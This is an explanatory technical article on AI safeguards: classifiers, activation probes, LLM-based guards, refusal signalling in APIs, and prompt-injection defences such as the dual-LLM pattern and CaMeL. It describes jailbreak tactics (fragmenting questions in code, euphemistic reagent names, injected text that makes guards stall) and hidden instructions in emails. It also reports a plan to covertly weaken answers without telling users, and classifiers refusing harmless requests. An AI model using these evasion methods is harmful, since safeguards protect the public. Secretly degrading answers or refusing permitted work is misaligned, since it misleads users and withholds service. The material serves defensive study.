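Suppose one of the chemical supplier's customers wants instructions for making a poison gas. An input classifier can stop the request before the model writes anything, but the customer writes everything the classifier reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful question into pieces, scattered them through harmless computer code so that no single passage looked dangerous, and told the model to reassemble them.

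An output classifier is harder to evade in this way, because a useful answer has to contain the instructions however the customer phrased the question. But the customer can also tell the model how to phrase the answer. In the same tests, attackers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which appears harmless when the classifier is given only the reply. An output classifier also has to classify unfinished text, and the customer keeps whatever arrived before the classifier flagged the reply.

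A linear probe multiplies a model's activations by learned weights and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The customer cannot set the activations directly, but the model computes them from the customer's text. Anthropic argues that manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) optimised prompts against probes on several open models and found that the difficulty depends on the model. The attack weakened the probe on a transformer, the design behind most language models, but the probe on Falcon-Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent update, still flagged all 100 prompts.

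Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Once a probe detects harm, the server can send a fixed refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan also tried pushing the model's activations towards refusal whenever the probe fired, but this worked no better than the fixed message.

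### Anthropic's first system

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined an input classifier with an output classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying certain chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and replies for each topic. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples or wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and the researchers trained the classifiers, which are also language models, on the results. When the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and retrain.

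The output classifier gives a score at every token, which estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. The server stops the reply when a score passes the threshold and cannot take that decision back, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training on the highest score alone was unstable, because only one token in each reply then affects the classifier. The researchers therefore blended the two:

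> prediction at token *t* = (1 − ω) × score at *t* + ω × highest score so far

They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on nearly every question in a field. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Many of the best reports relied on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or on producing very long answers. Both tactics exploited the scoring more than the classifiers.

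One report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had detected the harm, but a server fault let up to 128 more tokens through afterward. A provider therefore has to test both whether the classifier detects harm and whether the server then stops the output.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. A revised version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it refused about 19 more than the model alone, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It increased computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results don't show how well the revised version resists attack. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme for the first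 generation had found one universal jailbreak.

### The successor

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt and so can detect that "food flavorings" stands for something else. It took 50% more compute than the two classifiers, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. The smaller classifier could raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only led to a check by the exchange classifier.

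In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. Training it was difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless question, and only one of them may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm during the shared opening. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each average *z*ₜ the weight

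> *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*)

where the sum covers all positions in the exchange. Positions where the probe predicts no harm get almost no weight, so it can call the opening harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty. The averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the server combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

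Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. The table counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
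| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The ranking by robustness is much less certain because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If attempts were independent and the final system were no better than the exchange classifier, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The final test took an estimated 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

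Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the first row of the table, which comes from newer classifiers of the old design. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, when the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. It counts every flagged request, including any that were harmful.

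Disguising a request also gives the attacker less accurate answers. Two of the jailbreaks that hide both question and answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

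### Google's probes for hacking requests

Requests for help with cyberattacks were harder for Google to detect with probes, because many legitimate requests from programmers and security staff look similar. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so an attacker can bury a harmful request in harmless text. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each in a prompt of a million tokens, and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Using the highest score instead would catch the request, but then any one of the million tokens could trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes weighted averages, each over ten neighbouring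 tokens, and uses the highest.

They compared it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to act as a classifier.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
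| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model and makes fewer mistakes on some tests. It does much worse on attacks that develop over several turns or hide in a story. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe's decision when its score was very high or very low and Gemini's otherwise. The combination had a lower overall error than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide.

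Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Its researchers are more cautious than Anthropic about what probes can withstand, and write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Another model produced the stories in the last row in a single rewrite, without feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

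A low rate of false alarms can still mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests:

> correct share of blocks = 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

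Reducing false alarms to 0.01% would raise this share to about 49%, while raising detection from 95% to 100% would barely change it. A provider therefore should not treat one block as evidence that a customer meant harm. If it closed accounts automatically after a block, it would mostly close the wrong ones.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens to the flagged request. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately tuned the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

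Such a margin affects some subjects more than others, which averages over all sessions hide. At first the classifiers blocked almost all biology. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, although the question later worked (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the classifiers active. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, though virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them.

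The system card for Fable 5.1 describes a similar compromise for computer security. Anthropic widened the safety margin because the model had become more capable, but it reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifiers still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

Some false alarms are unrelated to the topic. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up a code between user and model, but harmless data can also look like a code. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns developers that encoded data, identifiers for saved versions of a program, and long, complicated system messages can set off the filters. An outsider who can add encoded data to a document might therefore provoke a refusal even though the fixed test string no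 longer works.

### What a test without failures can show

If a classifier stops all 300 attacks in a test, the same calculation as for the 1,000 hostile emails gives a 95% upper bound, *p*, on its failure rate:

> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. As with the emails, it does not cover an attacker who changes the wording after each failure and repeats whatever works.

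In Anthropic's own tests, paid testers made 569,000 attempts against the version with two classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. If these attempts were independent trials, the upper bound on the chance of an attempt finding one would be about 1 in 190,000. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and considerable effort. An attacker who has found one can reuse it on every question until the provider blocks it.

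In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that stops this technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and combines its classifiers with safety training, access controls and later analysis of misuse.

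### When the guard is itself a language model

Kramár and colleagues used Gemini as a classifier by placing the user's prompt after a set of instructions and reading the verdict from Gemini's reply. Such a classifier has the same weakness as the model it protects, because it reads the attacker's text in the same input as its instructions and writes its verdict as tokens that depend on both. Text that tells the classifier to approve the request, or imitates a finished assessment, may change the verdict.

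The safe encoder keeps reserved tokens out of the guard's input. The server can compare the verdict token's probability with a threshold, as it can for a refusal token, but the attacker can still influence that probability.

Guards that reason in writing before they decide can also take too long. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied guards that check each action of an AI agent before it happens, so the agent has to wait until the guard finishes. Text on a web page or in a file could make such a guard write a far longer analysis than it needed. Text that the researchers developed on one open model made guards built on eight others write 13 to 63 times as many tokens. In complete agent systems, the delay grew by a factor of up to 148, which would turn a one-second check into one of about two and a half minutes. If several agents share a guard, one document can delay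 them all.

Limiting the guard's output stops the delay, but the system must then decide what to do when a check is unfinished. If it allows the action (*failing open*), the attacker has bypassed the guard. If it blocks the action (*failing closed*), the attacker has forced a refusal. More capable guards are not necessarily safer, since some followed the planted text more faithfully and wrote even more.

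A classifier that returns only a score avoids this problem because it writes no analysis, and the compute it needs depends on the length of the text it reads. Fixed rules need even less compute and suit simple conditions such as the bank's transfer limit. But Zhou and colleagues point out that both methods are poor at handling danger that depends on context, such as a series of actions that each look harmless. A system could use a score to decide the checks that its reasoning guard fails to finish, and block any irreversible action that remains uncertain.

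### Who produced the refusal

A guard can look effective because the model behind it refuses. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by counting. When a guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never consults the model, so no request can count as refused by both. The guard's share of the refusals is therefore

> guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals)

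WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, was placed in front of two open models that also accept images. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

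Only an evaluator can produce the result in the last row, because a deployed guard never receives the undisguised request. Some published test programs accidentally give the guard that request because they store both versions in a single field. A developer who relied on such a test would expect 98 blocks but get about 30 in deployment.

The result in the first row can happen in any system that accepts images. In a related test with a third model, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were sent as text. It blocked no pictures, whether they were harmless or contained the same harmful requests, because the software never passed it the images. A guard that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in each format.

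Counting all refusals together can hide this difference. With one model, the guard that read images produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while a text-only guard produced none of the 91. Both systems looked safe because this model refused most of the requests by itself. Pixtral, the other model, usually answered them. Image attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that read images.

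To measure how much harm the guard prevents, a developer has to run the same attacks with the guard on and off. The guard's share of refusals doesn't measure this, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Sharma and colleagues ran this comparison on a sample of their testers' prompts. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

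## Reporting a refusal to the application

An application has to detect a refusal before it can retry the request, inform the user or record what happened. *Handle streaming refusals*, part of Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, lists three forms of refusal. If a classifier stops the reply, the server sends a successful response whose *stop reason*, a field that records why generation ended, is "refusal". If the input fails a validation or copyright check, the server returns an error. If the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A program that checks for only one form will miss the other two.

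### Five ways to report a refusal

**Plain text** works for people, but a program has to interpret it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied at least partly with 21% of them, and in 2% of cases a safety filter returned an error. In the rest, the model replied without delivering what the user had asked for. A program that counted only errors would have found about one refusal in forty. Some replies announced a refusal and then gave the answer, or did the reverse, so the researchers judged each reply by what it delivered.

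**Error codes** are harder to overlook because most programs already handle failed requests separately. Google's *Safety settings* describes this design for the Interactions API. A blocked request fails with HTTP status 400, the general code for a bad request, and the server withholds the blocked content. A second code gives the reason, but "safety" can refer to either a blocked input or a blocked reply. Google's older method, generateContent, returns a response instead of an error. If a filter blocks the prompt, the response includes a prompt feedback field but no candidate replies. If a filter blocks the reply, the response includes a finish reason but no content. A developer who moves from one interface to the other has to rewrite the check.

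OpenAI also uses an error code, `cyber_policy`, for its specialised cybersecurity models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the code can mean that the company has temporarily suspended access. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, it can also mean that a single request looked suspicious, and the error may arrive partway through a reply. If an application does not send an identifier for each end user, a suspension can cover the whole organisation, so one user's requests could cut off everyone else.

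**Stop reasons** appear in successful responses. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven, including the normal end of a turn, a length limit and a refusal. Another means that the model wrote a string the developer had chosen. If the chemical supplier chose the word REFUSED as that string, a customer could trigger the signal by asking what the word means, as with the bank's DECLINED.

**Typed fields** can carry the model's own refusals. OpenAI lets developers require replies in a fixed structure, or schema, such as a record with a product name and a price. A refusal may not fit the schema, so OpenAI returns it in a separate `refusal` field, which the program can detect without interpreting the wording. There is no such field for abstaining when the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values in that case, and suggests telling it to return empty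 values instead. The program also has to check the finish reason, which is "content_filter" if a filter stopped the reply partway.

**Tool calls** can also signal a refusal, as with the exit tool that Ensign and colleagues tested. Anthropic's server would give such a call the same stop reason as an ordinary tool call, such as a weather lookup, so the application has to recognise the refusal by the tool's name.

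| Form | Usual source of the refusal | What the program checks | How the program can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The model | The meaning of the reply | The wording is unfamiliar, or the reply changes the subject |
| Error code | An input check or a classifier | The HTTP status and the code | It treats the refusal as a technical fault and resends the request |
| Stop reason | A classifier | One field in a successful response | It looks only for errors |
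| Typed field | The model | Whether the field has a value | It reads only the field for the answer |
| Tool call | The model | The name of the tool | It has no rule for that tool |

### A refused request from start to finish

Suppose the chemical supplier's assistant runs on Claude Fable 5. A university customer asks which reagent inactivates a bacterial toxin, and a classifier wrongly flags the question as dangerous. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens next.

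1. **The server reports the refusal.** The HTTP status is 200, which means success, and the stop reason is "refusal". An accompanying record gives a category, here "bio", and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic may change the explanation's wording, so the program should display it and not search it. The category can be empty, so the program should rely on the stop reason.
2. **The application discards any partial output.** If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the reply is empty. If it acted later, the application may already hold part of an answer.
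3. **Another model tries the same request.** Anthropic sets safeguards to match each model's capability, so a weaker model may be able to answer. The supplier can write the retry itself or have the server do it within the original request. For a server retry, it can accept the model Anthropic recommends for the category or name up to three of its own. Here it has named Claude Opus 4.8.
4. **The customer gets an answer from Opus 4.8.** The response names the model that wrote it and has a normal stop reason. It also contains a *fallback block*, a separate item in the list of content that records which model declined, the category and which model took over.
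5. **The application returns the block on the next turn.** It has to send the block back exactly where it appeared, because the server uses its position to validate the records of the models' reasoning around it. If a request contains reasoning from both sides of the block and the block is missing or has moved, the server rejects the request.
6. **Later turns go straight to Opus 4.8.** The server keeps this routing for about an hour. These responses contain no fallback block, because no model declined the turn.

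Step 2 changes if the supplier has turned on the server's retry and streams replies, showing them to the customer as the model writes them. Opus 4.8 then continues from the partial text, and the fallback block marks where it took over. The application keeps the text before and after the block.

The fallback block is a control marker that customers cannot create, as long as the application puts everything they type into text items. If a customer types an exact copy of the block into the chat, the result is ordinary text.

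The retry covers only refusals by classifiers. If Fable 5 itself writes a refusal, the server treats it as a finished answer. If Opus 4.8 has reached its rate limit, the server returns the original refusal, so refusals can reach the application during busy periods. When a classifier refuses a request for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, Anthropic recommends no other model and tells developers to change the prompt. A required output field called "reasoning" can trigger this kind of refusal by accident.

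### How applications lose the signal

An application that checks only for errors will miss a refusal returned with status 200. Anthropic also labels refused requests in a batch "succeeded". In its hosted agent service, a refused turn can have the same stop reason as a turn that ended normally, so the application also has to check the accompanying record.

Searching the text for apologies also misses refusals that leave the reply empty or cut it off partway. If a reply stopped after "The usual reagent is", a program could display it as an answer.

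A developer may try to fix the empty reply by saving "Sorry, I can't help with that" as the assistant's message. The customer sees a sensible sentence, but the saved conversation no longer shows that the refusal came from a classifier. On the next turn, the model receives a refusal it didn't generate, which may make it decline harmless follow-up questions. The application should show the notice to the customer but leave it out of the text sent to the model.

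An agent system can lose a refusal when one model calls another. Anthropic warns that the retry setting does not carry over to model calls made while a tool is running. Suppose a main agent asks a second agent to look for problems in a file, and a classifier refuses the second agent's request. If the software returns only the second agent's empty text, the main agent may conclude that the file has no problems.

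### Handling and counting refusals

A basic procedure has six steps.

1. Check the HTTP status. If the error code indicates a policy block, record a refusal and do not resend the request to the same model.
2. Check the stop reason and any refusal field before using the text.
3. Discard partial output unless another model has continued it. Do not run tool calls from the part that a model abandoned.
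4. If the request is suitable, retry it on another model. Limit retries for each request, since one turn may involve several agents and several refusals, and set up the retry on every route that calls a model.
5. If no model answers, show the user a message from the application that names the category, if there is one, and suggests what to do next.
6. Record the refusal outside the conversation, and remove or rephrase the refused turn before continuing.

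The message in step 5 should be informative. Li, Wang and colleagues review earlier studies in which users rated brief denials as more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

For monitoring, Anthropic suggests counting refusals and answers from fallback models, and raising an alarm when the two counts diverge. Turns that go straight to the fallback model distort this comparison. One refused question followed by nine such turns adds one refusal and ten fallback answers, which could hide nine unanswered refusals elsewhere. Counting the requests that still end in a refusal is safer.

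| Rate to monitor | How to calculate it | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier refusals | Requests that any model declined ÷ all requests, by model and category | The classifier is stricter, customers are asking different questions, or someone has planted text |
| Unanswered refusals | Requests that end in a refusal ÷ requests that any model declined | A route has no retry, or the fallback model has reached its limit |
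| Direct fallbacks | Turns that go straight to the fallback model ÷ all turns | More customers are getting the weaker model for whole conversations |
| Policy errors | Requests that return a policy code ÷ all requests | The provider has suspended a user or the whole account |
| Refusals in text | Refusals ÷ replies in a sample | The model or its instructions have changed |

Measuring the last rate requires a way to recognise refusals in prose. Matching common phrases can work on fixed test questions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites a study in which phrase matching came close to the judgments of three human annotators. But for a base model that had not learned the usual phrases, matching found refusals in 0.4% of replies, while a classifier found them in 3.2%.

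*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a project that used models to edit people's texts. The researchers had to remove refusals from the results and found that a language model identified them better than keywords did. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples that no list of apologies would catch. Chinese models changed the topic, left out information or repeated the state's position when asked about politically sensitive subjects. A language model can detect such cases by judging what each reply delivers. For 95 of 100 replies, the judge used by Li, Wang and colleagues agreed with people about whether the model had complied. A developer could run such a judge on a sample of replies and have a person check some of its verdicts.

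### The dispute over silent restrictions

A provider can also suppress the signal deliberately. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Willison (2026) quotes a passage, since removed, about requests for help with developing leading language models. When Anthropic's system detected such a request, it would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or adjusting a small part of its parameters. Fable 5 would still answer, with no switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

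Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic would still use its best model for the same kind of research.

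Anthropic apologised on 10 June and made the restriction visible. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that flagged requests would openly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason. It also defended the restriction as a national security measure to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's apps switch to an Opus model and inform the user. The programming interface blocks the request and returns a category, unless the developer has turned on the retry. The change addressed the complaint about concealment but not Howard's complaint about the restriction. Willison welcomed it but wrote that it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals.

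### How much to tell the caller

In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe visible ones, so those take longer to make robust. An invisible safeguard can target fewer requests and raise few false alarms. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi calls a visible block an "oracle" that shows attackers whether each new wording gets through. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false alarms while it improved its classifiers.

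thezvi still concluded that hiding it was worse. A user who receives a poor answer cannot tell an ordinary mistake from deliberate weakening, so suspicion spreads to requests that the safeguard never touched. He argued that openly switching models on 0.3% of requests would do less damage than making people worry about 3% of them. These figures illustrate his argument and are not measurements, but the practical costs of secrecy are clear. A developer cannot appeal against a restriction they do not know about or send the request to another model. A researcher who compares models could publish results from weakened answers.

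Users may also discover a secret restriction. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical test for detecting providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The substitute's replies stand out because the advertised model would have been unlikely to write them. A restriction on 0.03% of traffic would be hard to find at random, since 1,000 ordinary requests would have only a 26% chance (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of including an affected one. But someone who builds training systems would send many more relevant requests. The test might not detect the weakened answers Anthropic had planned, because they would have come from a modified version of the advertised model.

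A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, mentions plans to notify users when the model's security checks reroute their requests. OpenAI's later system displays a notice when a request needs extra checks and may offer to retry it on a faster but less capable model. OpenAI states that this control will not switch models without telling the user.

These arguments support telling callers that a refusal occurred and giving its broad category, while withholding the classifier's score and the passage that triggered the refusal. The category is enough for a developer to choose a response, but a score could guide an attacker, as the red flag token's probability could. Anthropic's current interface roughly does this. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September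 2026, the charge applied to categories in which Anthropic had measured few false alarms, including biology. The supplier would therefore pay for the refused question about the toxin, even though its customer had a legitimate reason to ask.

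## Keeping untrusted text out of the steps that choose actions

Trained refusals, probes and classifiers all estimate whether a text is dangerous, and all miss some attacks. A designer can instead keep untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into three parts. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. A *quarantined* model reads emails, web pages and files but has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program between the two models, runs the tools and stores each result under a name such as $VAR1.

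The privileged model can have $VAR1 summarised and the result shown to the user, but it receives only the variable names, which work like placeholders in a parameterised query. Willison allowed one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the output is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

### How CaMeL runs a request

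Willison's design keeps strangers from choosing the actions but still lets them influence the values those actions use. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send the quarterly report to the address in Bob's email. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

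1. **The privileged model writes a program.** It sees Maria's sentence and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the report",
                                email, EmailAddress)
report  = get_file("quarterly report")
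send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

2. **An interpreter runs the program.** The interpreter is conventional software, and only it can call the tools. At the second instruction, it gives Bob's email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.

3. **The interpreter labels every value.** A label records where the value came from and who may read it. The address comes from an email, which outsiders can write, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.

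4. **A policy checks each tool call.** The policy is a short function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might require a trusted recipient who may read the attachment.

Labels combine by fixed rules. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set them out for FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. If a value *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, then

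> readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)
>
> writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Anyone who could write to either document may have influenced the summary.

### What a hidden instruction can change

Suppose Bob's email quotes a message from a stranger, who has hidden an instruction in it.

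| Hidden instruction | Two models without policies | CaMeL with a policy on recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Forward last month's invoices too | No effect, because the program has no step that sends invoices | No effect |
| Use the stranger's address for the report | The report goes to the stranger | The interpreter blocks the email or asks Maria |
| Say that the email contains no address | The report does not go out | The report does not go out |

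Text in the email that imitates a turn from Maria would not add a step either, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything opened the email. The fake turn could only change what the quarantined model returns.

The policy also creates a problem for Maria, because Bob's real address comes from the same email as the stranger's and so has the same label. Unless the real address is already on a trusted list, the interpreter has to block the legitimate email too or ask her to approve it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an extension of CaMeL, uses almost the same program as an example of a plan that its checker rejects.

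If Maria had asked for the covering note to include a summary of Bob's email, the stranger could have falsified that summary. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing instructions for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. A policy could require the text of every message the assistant sends to be trusted, but then the assistant could never send a summary of an outsider's email.

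A value can also leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses computer-checked proofs, analyses an assistant whose quarantined model reads both an email and the user's private notes. An injection makes the model quote the notes in its reply, which the program then sends. Separating the models does not prevent this, but labelling the notes as private does, because the reply inherits the label and the policy blocks it from being sent.

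### What the policies cost

Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests largely support the claim for security, but CaMeL's policies also stop many legitimate tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies, alongside their own agent, Randori.

| System, using GPT-5.2 | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
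|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori with policies | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

The completion rates come from only 16 different tasks, so their margins of error are about 19 to 27 points. The drop when CaMeL's policies are on is still large, and it was similar with a second model.

Separating the models stopped most of the attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that would not normally appear in a program for the user's task. The only attack that succeeded against CaMeL without policies did so because the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any tool. The file's author could then choose the agent's actions, which the design was meant to prevent.

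Other tests of CaMeL gave similar results. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 with Claude Haiku 4.5. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of them with no such defence. These runs used different models and settings, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

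Randori completes more tasks partly because its planning model can *endorse* a data flow, declaring in advance that a particular untrusted value may reach a sensitive tool. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the plan can endorse the payment details in that file. The policies would otherwise block such tasks, but endorsement also lets anyone who can change the file change the payment, which is how both successful attacks on Randori worked.

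Another option is to ask the user. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, worries that people who see constant requests for approval will start to accept everything. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that many ordinary agents already ask before every consequential action, so labels can reduce the number of requests. Their agent, Prudentia, has access to the policies when it plans and can ask the user to endorse a whole document, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. On AgentDojo, this cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But the count assumes that users approve the right things, and a user who endorses a document also endorses any instruction hidden in it.

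Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking through such rules himself. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies because any set they chose would have been arbitrary and would have determined the results.

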